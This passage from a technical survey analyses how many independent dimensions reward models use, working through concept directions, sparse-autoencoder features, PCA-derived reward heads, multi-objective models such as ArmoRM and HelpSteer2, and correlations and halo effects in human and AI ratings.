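The models differ more clearly in which components contribute most to the score. Each model has 64 components, an attention block and a feed-forward block in each of its 32 layers. Nadaf listed the top ten for each quality and compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either. In Skywork the overlap is 0.82 to 1.00, so any two lists share nine or ten components. In ArmoRM it is 0.43 to 0.67, so they share six to eight. Skywork seems to rely on much the same components to score all four qualities, while ArmoRM's main components vary more with the quality.

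The cosine between two reward directions is also an unreliable guide to whether their scores agree. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a new reward direction to the choices in Community Alignment, using Skywork's embeddings. Its cosine with Skywork's own reward head was only 0.05, but their scores correlated at 0.75. This can happen when the embeddings vary far more along some directions than others. For example, if the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along each of two others, the reward heads (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but their scores correlate at 0.92. Each score has a variance of 109, of which 100 comes from the direction they share.

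### Large contributions with little effect

The last feed-forward block ranked among the top ten components by contribution to the score in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models.

This ranking can be misleading, as Nadaf showed by replacing a component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.60 points, more than any other component, but replacing its activity had almost no effect on the score. Replacing the activity of the first feed-forward block, whose contribution was unremarkable, moved the score by 30.31 points.

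Early components can have large effects because every later layer uses their output. They may write almost nothing along w themselves and still determine what later layers write there. Late components matter less when other pathways compensate for them.

A full set of replacements takes about 30 minutes per pair, so Nadaf ran the test on only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and used the roughly 695 pairs per model for other measurements. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork, with values from −0.45 to −0.07, and −0.03 for ArmoRM, with values from −0.28 to 0.13. These pairs are enough to show that a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect, but not how often the two don't match.

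The largest effect, a shift of 30 points, is another reason for caution because it is far larger than the preference it was meant to explain. Skywork's scores for preferred and rejected responses differ by an average of 6.4 points on the helpfulness pairs. Inserting one response's early activity into another may have produced a mixture that resembles neither.

Nadaf also added multiples of concept directions to Skywork's activations, and the score rose linearly with the multiple for each of six concepts. Each slope was about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept direction and the reward head. If the addition happens at the last layer, a linear reward head guarantees this pattern, and the experiment only measures the cosine again.

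The concept directions are also hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both directions had positive cosines with Skywork's reward head (0.26 and 0.25). This can happen if the texts used to define the two directions share some other quality that raises the score, such as being better written. When Nadaf instead compared confident and less confident versions of the same answer, Skywork scored the confident ones lower on average, though this test used only two pairs.

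### Eleven concepts with an effective rank of 3.48

Eldagla and colleagues measured how distinct such concept directions are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote contrasting pairs of responses for eleven concepts, including safety, values, factuality, helpfulness, diversity and formatting. The researchers embedded the pairs with Skywork, calculated one direction per concept, and computed the entropy effective rank from the singular values. The effective rank was 3.48 for all eleven concepts and 1.54 for the five that concern quality. The directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

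For comparison, two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 have an effective rank of 1.36 by the same measure, so the five quality concepts are only slightly more varied than two nearly identical vectors.

Skywork's safety and values directions have a cosine of 0.98, so a reward head could hardly treat them differently. The difference between the two unit vectors has a length of only 0.2, and w would need a very large component along it to give them clearly different weights. Most of their similarity comes from components perpendicular to w, which have no effect on the score. Each direction has a cosine of a little over 0.4 with w, and this accounts for only about 0.19 of their cosine with each other.

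This looks like dimensional collapse, but it could also come from the example text. A model that writes an unsafe response may also make it ruder, less helpful and contrary to common values, in which case the directions would overlap even in an embedding that separated these attributes perfectly. Running the same text through the original backbone, before reward training, would show how much of the overlap was added by that training.

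The choice of concepts also changes the count. Eldagla and colleagues wanted more distinct concepts for an artificial population of users, so they dropped the quality cluster and added six stylistic concepts. The new set of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19. A different model, Claude Opus 4.6, generated the text for this set, which may account for part of the increase.

To test the writer's influence directly, the researchers gave two models identical instructions for six concepts and compared the resulting directions:

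| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Sampling noise can't explain the disagreement, since the directions from two halves of either model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99 with each other. The direction for repetition reversed between the two models' examples, even though both sets looked correct on inspection. A researcher could therefore conclude that a reward model favours repetition or disfavours it, depending on whose examples they used. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the text or averaging over several.

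### Scores as sums of sparse features

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need to write examples for concepts chosen in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model itself, in a design called SARM. They first train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, taken at the ends of sentences in general text. They then discard the later layers, freeze the autoencoder's encoder and attach a reward head to its features. The score is

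r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where z is a feature's value for the response and w is its weight. For the larger model there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Multiplying each active feature's value by its weight gives its exact share of the score.

GPT-4o named the features from text that activated them. One feature with a positive weight concerns ethical considerations, and one with a negative weight concerns harmful actions and advice. The names are approximate. For example, the ethics feature activates on advice never to request sensitive information by email, but also on a stock offer to answer further questions.

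The researchers then changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for other responses changed little. Because the weight is applied in the last step, changing it can only alter the scores of responses that activate the feature. The experiment therefore confirms that the feature is active mainly on safe answers to safety prompts, but it doesn't test whether making an answer safer would activate the feature.

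SARM's transparency did not reduce its accuracy. Its larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so interpretable features helped, but a reward model can do fairly well without them.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, apply an autoencoder to a finished reward model instead. Their reward models learned from about 102,000 comparisons that focus on safety, and the autoencoder has 16,384 features. For each feature, they add up its activity over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected responses (h⁻), and calculate

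s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with a positive s is more active in chosen responses. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest ratings.

The top-ranked feature has an s of 0.59, so it is at least about four times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. The feature may be active in chosen responses that mention something harmful in order to refuse or criticise it, which the description would not cover.

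The formula for s uses the contrast between chosen and rejected responses but not the reward head, so a feature can have a large s and little influence on the score. Shi and colleagues did show that the features track safety in the data. When they used the features to select which training comparisons to alter, the retrained reward models changed much more on safety than on ordinary chat. The number 32 depends on how many features GPT-4o examined and where the researchers set the threshold, so it is not a count of safety dimensions.

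### What feature imprint measures

Feature imprint doesn't look inside the reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response in HH-RLHF had each of 19 attributes, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

score = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + e

Each t is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if not, α is a constant for the prompt, and e is the remainder. The coefficient β is the attribute's imprint, the average difference in score between responses with and without it when the other attributes are the same.

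Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on HH-RLHF and an earlier one trained only on other data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 2.09 points has an 89 per cent chance of winning a comparison, and one that leads by 0.81 points has a 69 per cent chance.

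These coefficients come closer than probe accuracy to measuring what moves the score, because they are fitted to predict the score itself. But they are still associations, so an attribute missing from the list can inflate the coefficient of one that tends to accompany it. The researchers also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

The method is also poorly suited to finding attributes that the reward model merges. The researchers remove an attribute when the others explain more than 80 per cent of its variation, because the regression can't reliably estimate its separate effect. If honest responses were nearly always helpful too, the researchers might remove honesty or helpfulness before the regression could show whether the reward model distinguishes them.

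Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1 per cent of the dataset in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model then agreed with the annotators on 71 per cent of pairs, down from 74 per cent. Of the attributes they tracked, only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When a preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by 13 per cent. Tone itself therefore appears to affect the score somewhat, though a rewrite can change other things too.

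### How many features carry most of the reward

None of these methods has measured how many independent dimensions reward models use to represent human values. Nadaf proposes testing this directly by ranking sparse features by their alignment with the reward head and counting how many are needed to reproduce most of the variation in the scores, but lists this as future work. Zhang and colleagues could do the same with SARM's exact feature contributions, but they report only selected features and their weights.

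SARM shows that a reward model can score a single response with few features. In a version built on a smaller backbone, the benchmark score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active features per response varied from 48 to 240. But different responses activate different features, so thousands could matter across a dataset.

Counting features would also overstate the number of values. SARM has separate features for harmful actions and advice, violence and crime, instructions for illegal acts, and the risks of breaking the law. All four have negative weights, and a person might see them as one objection to helping with crime.

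In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting the dimensions. They look for sparse features that are active more often in preferred than in rejected responses, or the reverse, and take the top K of each kind. A small network then predicts preferences from the embedding's projections onto those 2K directions. Accuracy fell when K was below 128 and stopped improving above it, which suggests that about 256 directions are enough to predict preferences.

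However, random directions worked almost as well. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, the selected directions reached 94.4 per cent accuracy on a safety dataset and random ones reached 93.0 per cent. On questions about truthfulness, the figures were 93.6 and 90.7 per cent. The count of 256 therefore mostly reflects how many projections are needed to preserve the useful information in an embedding, regardless of what they mean. Liu and colleagues also used activations from ordinary language models rather than trained reward models, and each of their datasets tests mainly one attribute, either safety or truthfulness.

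## Principal components of reward model embeddings

Preference directions can also come directly from comparison data, without named concepts or sparse features. Luo and colleagues' method, Decomposed Reward Models, runs PCA on the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings and uses each component as a separate reward head. An embedding with 2,048 entries yields 2,048 components, far too many for each to count as a value. To get a meaningful count, we need to know how the components relate to preference.

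### From components to reward heads

The backbone stays fixed. As before, z is the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. The method ranks the principal components of these differences by variance. Any component can score a response the way a trained reward head does, by a dot product with the response's embedding.

PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction. If v is a principal component, so is −v, though one might reward jokes and the other penalise them. Luo and colleagues therefore keep both, and the 100 heads in their experiments are 50 components and their negatives.

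The heads can then adapt to a new user or attribute from a few labelled comparisons. Head i gets the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is its average Bradley-Terry loss on those comparisons. The rule is adapted from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, who used it to combine heads trained on the same preference data. Eldagla and colleagues instead learn their basis rewards from many users' comparisons.

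### Results on 550,000 comparisons

Luo and colleagues ran PCA on 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. Their two main backbones were existing reward models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested the heads on RewardBench and on five categories of the Reasonable Preference Reversal test (RPR), which covers personalised preferences that depend on context. The table compares a single head trained on the same data with the best of the 100 component heads, which are numbered from 0.

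| Accuracy | Trained head, 2B | Trained head, 8B | Best component head, 2B | Best component head, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 0.733 | 0.862 | 0.735 (head 0) | 0.869 (head 0) |
| RPR overall | 0.714 | 0.853 | 0.735 (head 0) | 0.839 (head 0) |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.719 | 0.798 (heads 9, 26) | 0.899 (head 10) |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.838 | 0.825 (head 12) | 0.912 (head 5) |
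| Creativity | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.885 (head 12) | 0.981 (head 37) |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.881 (head 34) | 0.964 (head 0) |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.893 | 0.964 (head 9) | 0.952 (heads 37, 74) |

Head 0 performs about as well as the trained head overall, but other heads do best on most of the specific qualities. Nearly all the best heads have an index below 40. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets head 0 as the majority's preference and the others as different aspects of preference. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a high average on two benchmarks doesn't measure what most people want.

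Head 0 may do so well because of earlier reward training. Ray2333's model cards on Hugging Face state that the smaller model had already been trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same collection that Luo and colleagues later used for PCA, and that the larger model's backbone also came from an earlier reward model. Such training separates chosen and rejected responses along the reward head, by more for some pairs than for others, which can make that direction one of the most variable. PCA may therefore have recovered a direction that supervised training had created. Comparing head 0 with a trained head on a backbone without reward training would test this.

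### A sign error in the derivation

Luo and colleagues justify the use of PCA by arguing that reward training itself leads to a principal component. They first centre the differences z, so that their average is zero, and then look for the w that maximises

J(w) = average of log σ(w·z) − λ‖w‖²

The first term is the usual training objective, and the second, with λ above zero, penalises large weights. At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

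average of (1 − σ(w·z)) z = 2λw

When w·z is small, they approximate 1 − σ(w·z) by ½ + c(w·z), where c is a constant. Centring removes the ½ term and leaves

cΣw = 2λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This looks like the equation for an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue 2λ/c. Luo and colleagues call the connection approximate and don't claim that preference learning and PCA are equivalent.

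The negative sign of c is a more serious problem than the loose approximation. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ − x/4 and c = −¼. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0.

The exact objective gives the same answer. Both terms of J are concave, so any point with a zero gradient is a maximum. The gradient at w = 0 is half the average difference, which centring has set to zero, so w = 0 is a maximum. After centring, the best linear head therefore gives every response the same score.

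Luo and colleagues also state the problem with the length of w fixed at 1, which rules out w = 0. With centred data and small score differences, the objective is then approximately

−log 2 − ⅛ wᵀΣw

where wᵀΣw is the variance of the score differences. Every eigenvector of Σ is a stationary point of this expression, but the maximum is the eigenvector with the least variance, the last principal component instead of the first. The training losses show why. A head that scores both responses in every pair equally has a loss of 0.69. A head that puts the chosen response three points ahead in half the pairs and three points behind in the other half has an average loss of (0.05 + 3.05) / 2 = 1.55. If a direction carries no average preference, spreading the scores along it only makes the loss worse.

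### What training finds instead

Without centring, the ½ term survives. Let μ be the average of z, and let Σ now be the average of zzᵀ without subtracting the mean. The approximate solution is

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the exact solution points in a direction given by the same formula, with a different constant in place of 8λ.

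The reward formula has the same form as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual version, which adds a small constant to the within-group scatter for stability, inverts the result, and multiplies it by the difference between the group means. In the reward formula, w's component along each eigenvector of Σ is proportional to μ's component divided by the sum of the eigenvalue and 8λ. An average preference of a given size therefore receives less weight along directions with larger variance. If the penalty is very strong, w points along μ.

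PCA finds the directions in which responses vary most, which need not be the ones that predict what people prefer. Suppose the difference between chosen and rejected responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 in length, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in accuracy. If the two vary independently, length accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and is the first principal component, but a reward head that scores by length picks the chosen response only half the time. Reward training would put all the weight on accuracy and, if the differences are normally distributed, get about 84 per cent of pairs right.

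Without centring, the labels don't affect PCA, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses only changes the difference z to −z, and zzᵀ stays the same. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of each difference at random before running PCA. With centring, the default in the software Luo and colleagues used, the labels affect the components only by reducing the variance along μ, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

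Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that PCA has the same weakness in steering. They prove that the average difference is the best single vector, by squared error, for moving the embeddings of negative examples onto their positive counterparts. If every pair differed by the same vector, the average would recover it, but centred PCA could not, because the differences would have no variance. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with the average difference beat steering with the first component of the differences on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, accuracy was 90 per cent with the average and 68 per cent with the first component. In their plot of the corrigibility embeddings, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly at right angles to that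 component. Steering can behave differently from scoring, but the mismatch between variance and preference is the same. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar problem in searches for a truth direction, where the top component of paired differences may follow whatever feature is most salient.

High-variance directions are still useful when labels are scarce, because a few comparisons are enough to estimate their weights more precisely than those of other directions. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses which comparisons to label using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. For a comparison with even odds, the information about the weights w is ¼zzᵀ. If a direction has a hundredth of another's variance, the error in estimating its weight is therefore about ten times as large from the same number of comparisons.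 This supports using PCA to reduce the number of weights to estimate, but not to list values.

### Random heads get much of the gain

As a control in the adaptation experiments, Luo and colleagues replaced the principal components with 100 random directions and weighted them by the same rule. Each method received five labelled comparisons per category on RPR and 15 on RewardBench, except the single trained head, which did not adapt. The single head's scores for the 8B model differ slightly from those in the previous table.

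| Overall accuracy | RPR, 2B | RPR, 8B | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head | 0.714 | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Ensemble of trained heads | 0.721 | 0.832 | 0.740 | 0.873 |
| Random heads (uniform) | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.787 | 0.857 |
| Random heads (Gaussian) | 0.771 | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.868 |
| Principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.814 | 0.885 |

On RPR, random heads raised the smaller model's score from 0.714 to 0.848, which is 72 per cent of the gain from principal components. Most of that gain therefore doesn't depend on PCA finding meaningful directions.

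The weighting rule helps explain why random directions work. For a component v and its negative, the loss of −v exceeds the loss of v by exactly m, the average of v·z over the labelled examples. Leaving aside a rescaling of the embeddings, the net weight on v is proportional to

exp(−L)(1 − exp(−m))

which is positive when the chosen responses in the examples lie further along v, and negative when they don't. The combined head therefore leans toward the examples' own average difference. This restores the information that centring removed, and it can do so with any sufficiently varied set of directions. The single trained head had no such examples, so its lower score partly reflects missing information about the test.

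Principal components beat random heads on both models and both tests. The advantage was clearer on the larger model, where random heads scored below the trained head on RewardBench. The advantage was also large on gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model without reward training, where principal components scored 0.796 on RPR, compared with 0.746 for the trained head and 0.630 for random heads. Luo and colleagues report that principal components improved on this model's trained head by 7.8 per cent on RewardBench and 26 per cent on RPR, but those figures match the gains over random heads. The gains over the trained head were 9.4 per cent on RewardBench and 6.7 per cent on RPR.

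The trained ensemble barely improved on the single head, and its scores didn't vary across 20 sets of examples, which suggests that its heads were nearly identical. Lee and colleagues got larger gains from such ensembles. They also found that weighting heads by accuracy works better than weighting them by log loss, the rule used here. On one safety dataset, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6 to 71.3 per cent with accuracy weighting and to 62.3 per cent with log-loss weighting.

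Choosing the best head after seeing the test results also inflates the scores of individual heads. If 100 heads each guessed at random on 84 comparisons, about the size of the humour category, the standard deviation of their accuracies would be 0.055 and the best would reach roughly 0.64. The smaller model's 0.964 on humour is far above that, so head 9 tracks something that separates the funny responses from the others. Other differences are small. The larger model's gap between 0.940 and 0.964 on scientific rigour is about two comparisons.

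Even 0.64 is too low a standard for some categories. If the responses favoured for humour are also longer or livelier, a direction that tracks length or tone can score well without representing humour. The best single head of 100 random ones would be a fairer comparison, but Luo and colleagues report random heads only in weighted combinations.

### What 40 or 100 can count

The index 40 is a position in a ranking by variance. For these backbones and qualities, a strong head was usually among the more variable directions. Because each component comes with its negative, 40 heads could be as few as 20 distinct directions, depending on how the heads are numbered. The tests cover only nine categories, so they can't identify 40 separate values.

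Components and qualities don't match one to one. In the smaller model, head 9 is best for both humour and user-friendliness, and head 12 for both storytelling and creativity. PCA also forces its directions to be perpendicular, so they may not match values that are correlated. If humour and creativity each had a variance of 1 and their correlation was 0.6, the first component would be proportional to their sum, with a variance of 1.6, and the second to their difference, with a variance of 0.4, so each component would mix the two qualities.

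Luo and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 heads, which span only 50 directions. They suggest that the most meaningful directions lie among those 100. The limit may also come from the labels, since results with three examples were unstable and accuracy was sometimes higher with fewer heads. Lee and colleagues saw a similar levelling off with heads all trained on one objective. With ten labelled examples, average accuracy was 91.0 per cent for five heads, 93.0 for 25, 93.3 for 50 and 93.4 for 100. Accuracy can therefore level off even if the number of heads has not reached the number of values.

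The weights don't show how many independent dimensions there are either. In the smaller model, the weights for ordinary chat concentrate on the first few components, while those for safety are spread more evenly. Even weights could mean that safety depends on many directions, or only that no head has a much lower loss than the rest. Lee and colleagues measured this spread with the exponential of the entropy, which gave an average effective number of 43 heads out of 100. The number was highest, at 76, on a set of C++ problems, which they explain by the heads agreeing when correctness is objective. If so, a higher effective number means that the heads are more alike.

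The weights are more useful for comparing qualities. Luo and colleagues found that the weights for storytelling correlate at about 0.87 with those for humour and for creativity, while the weights for scientific rigour and storytelling correlate at −0.35. The model evidently uses similar combinations of heads for the three creative qualities, so they probably shouldn't be counted as three separate dimensions.

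## Reward models with several named objectives

The principal components of a reward model's embeddings have no names, so researchers must work out afterwards what each one rewards. Developers can instead name the qualities first, ask raters to score every response on each one, and train the reward model to predict all the ratings. Such a model outputs a vector, with one number for correctness, another for verbosity and so on. The policy update still needs a single score, so a further step combines these numbers. A vector of 19 predicted ratings may have far fewer than 19 independent dimensions, because ratings of different qualities tend to be correlated.

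### Training on ratings

Two datasets supply many of the ratings for this kind of training. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three human annotators rated each of 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses to about 64,000 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

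The HelpSteer2 reward model has five reward heads instead of one. Training minimises the squared error

‖Wᵀh − r‖²

where h is the embedding, r is the list of five ratings, and W has one column of weights per attribute. Ratings contain more information than choices. A pair of responses rated 5 and 1 gives the same record as a pair rated 3 and 2 once someone converts the ratings into a choice. Ratings are also comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

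To train policies, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined three of the five outputs:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

These weights were chosen because the weighted sum best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, so nobody had to decide how much coherence should matter relative to correctness.

### ArmoRM's 19 objectives

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a leading model of this type that year, with 19 objectives from eight datasets. Five came from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about code. The rest were a safety label and three ratings of overall quality. No response had all 19 ratings, so the loss skipped the missing ones. The list includes helpfulness twice because HelpSteer's human raters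 and GPT-4, which rated UltraFeedback, followed different instructions.

The researchers froze an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained only a linear layer with 19 outputs. A second small network, the gate, takes the prompt's embedding as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weight on safety should be large for a prompt that invites unsafe answers and small for a mathematics problem.

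Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so any set of non-negative weights would have favoured long responses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each objective:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

Each λᵢ was chosen to give the corrected objective zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If the Pearson correlations were zero instead, any fixed weighted sum of the corrected objectives would also be uncorrelated with verbosity. This doesn't necessarily hold for rank correlations, or when the weights change with the prompt. The correction may penalise useful detail along with padding.

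The final score is the sum of the corrected objectives, each multiplied by its gate weight. Since every objective is a linear function of the embedding h, the score for any one prompt is a dot product w·h. ArmoRM is in effect an ordinary reward head whose direction w changes with the prompt, within a space of at most 19 dimensions.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. The named objectives may not explain the whole gain, because the gate that weights them for each prompt also learned from ten preference datasets. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) also weights objectives by prompt, but trains a separate reward model for each of UltraFeedback's four aspects.

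### Are the named objectives independent?

The participation ratio is easy to compute from correlations. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for k ratings add up to k, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, so

participation ratio = k² / Σr²

For two ratings this is 2 / (1 + r²), which is 2 if the ratings are uncorrelated and 1 if they always move together. The UltraFeedback correlation in the table comes from *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), and the others come from Wang, Dong and colleagues.

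| Pair of ratings | Dataset and rater | Correlation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness | HelpSteer, people | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Helpfulness and correctness | HelpSteer2, people | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Helpfulness and coherence | HelpSteer2, people | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Helpfulness and verbosity | HelpSteer2, people | 0.06 | 1.99 |
| Truthfulness and instruction-following | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 0.63 | 1.43 |

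*HelpSteer* (2023) reports that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0 per cent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7 per cent (0.8525²), so the other three add about 0.3 percentage points.

This small gain also allows an estimate of how strongly correctness and coherence correlate. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. It can add so little to correctness only if the correlation between the two, ρ, is between about 0.69 and 0.79. The participation ratio for helpfulness, correctness and coherence is then

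9 / (3 + 2 × (0.73 + 0.40 + ρ²)) ≈ 1.4

for any ρ in that range. Three named qualities therefore vary almost like one.

The five HelpSteer2 attributes form ten pairs, and the published correlations with helpfulness cover four of them. The squares of those four correlations add up to 1.17, so the participation ratio for all five attributes is at most 25 / (5 + 2 × 1.17), or 3.4. Any correlation among the other six pairs would lower it further. Wang, Dong and colleagues used a combined score that, when applied to the human ratings with their published standard deviations, must have a correlation of at least 0.95 with helpfulness alone, whatever the correlation between correctness and coherence.

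A full matrix is available for a narrower subject. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) gives the rank correlations among four ratings of 11,892 answers:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Practicality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Practicality | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.63 |
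| Safety | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 1 |

The squared entries add up to 5.69, so the participation ratio is 16 / 5.69, or 2.8. The eigenvalues are 2.04, 0.97, 0.72 and 0.27, which gives an entropy rank of 3.2. Here correctness is nearly unrelated to the other qualities, whereas in HelpSteer2 it is almost the same as helpfulness. Random rating errors may have raised both counts.

Objectives from different reward models can also be unrelated or opposed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures how often two reward models order a pair of responses the same way. The two models systematically disagreed on dialogue, while their agreement on summaries was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

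### How rarely the objectives disagree

When objectives are correlated, the data contain few examples of what raters do if two qualities conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) measured how often two ratings favoured different responses, among pairs of responses that differed on both ratings. In HelpSteer, the more helpful response was less correct in 2.7 per cent of these pairs, less coherent in 6.7 per cent, and less verbose in 22.6 per cent. In UltraFeedback, helpfulness conflicted with each of the other three aspects in 16 to 19 per cent of pairs. If a reward model were trained on 10,000 HelpSteer pairs that differed in both helpfulness and correctness, the more helpful response would therefore be less correct in only about 270 of them.

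The same researchers had ArmoRM score 400 newly generated responses. Its helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for HelpSteer's human ratings. The human ratings were for different responses, and ArmoRM's predictions lack the random errors of individual raters, which by itself raises the correlation. ArmoRM may also separate the two qualities less well than people do.

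Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether such correlations make a reward model less reliable. They generated choices from a known formula, ¼ truthfulness plus ¾ instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. Raising that correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on new pairs where the qualities were negatively correlated, but only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on pairs like those in training.

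A list of objectives can also omit something people care about. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), people compared responses on how well they suited a particular user, and a reward model scored the same responses on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. None of the five scores correlated much with people's choices.

### Why ratings rise and fall together

Ratings on different objectives correlate partly because capable models usually write answers that are both accurate and clear, while weak models often write answers that are neither. The correlations therefore depend on which models wrote the responses. HelpSteer2 used responses from stronger models than HelpSteer did, and the average coherence rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. Coherence then had less room to vary, so its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85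 to 0.94. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly every response is coherent.

People still seem to care about coherence. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.5 per cent of annotators' written explanations for their choices included words related to coherence, and 49.4 per cent included words related to correctness, although the list of coherence words also included words about formatting.

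The other reason is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every rating. Suppose the accuracy and clarity of some responses are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. The rater's opinion of each response's tone adds the same amount to both ratings, and this amount has a variance of 1 across responses. The two ratings then have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because of the rater. If one person rated accuracy and another, with unrelated tastes in tone, rated clarity, the correlation would disappear.

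HelpSteer2's annotators each rated all five attributes of a response, so the correlations between their ratings may include a halo effect, as PRISM's may. Researchers can't separate this effect from real differences in quality using the published figures alone. They could do so by correlating one annotator's correctness ratings with another's helpfulness ratings of the same responses, then correcting for how closely annotators agree on each attribute.

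Overlapping definitions also add to the correlation. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a helpful assistant as one that, among other things, gives accurate information, which is also part of truthfulness.

### Halo effects in AI judges

AI judges can show a stronger version of this effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 rated machine-written summaries of news articles. Its ratings of coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the summary matches the article's facts) had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The participation ratio of the two ratings is 1.02 for GPT-4 and 1.82 for the experts.

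GPT-4 gave all four ratings in a single output, with coherence first and consistency second, so it had written the coherence rating before it produced the consistency rating. Stureborg and colleagues call the influence of earlier ratings on later ones an anchoring effect. The comparison doesn't show how closely the ratings would agree if GPT-4 gave each one separately. The experts also rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range lowers correlations.

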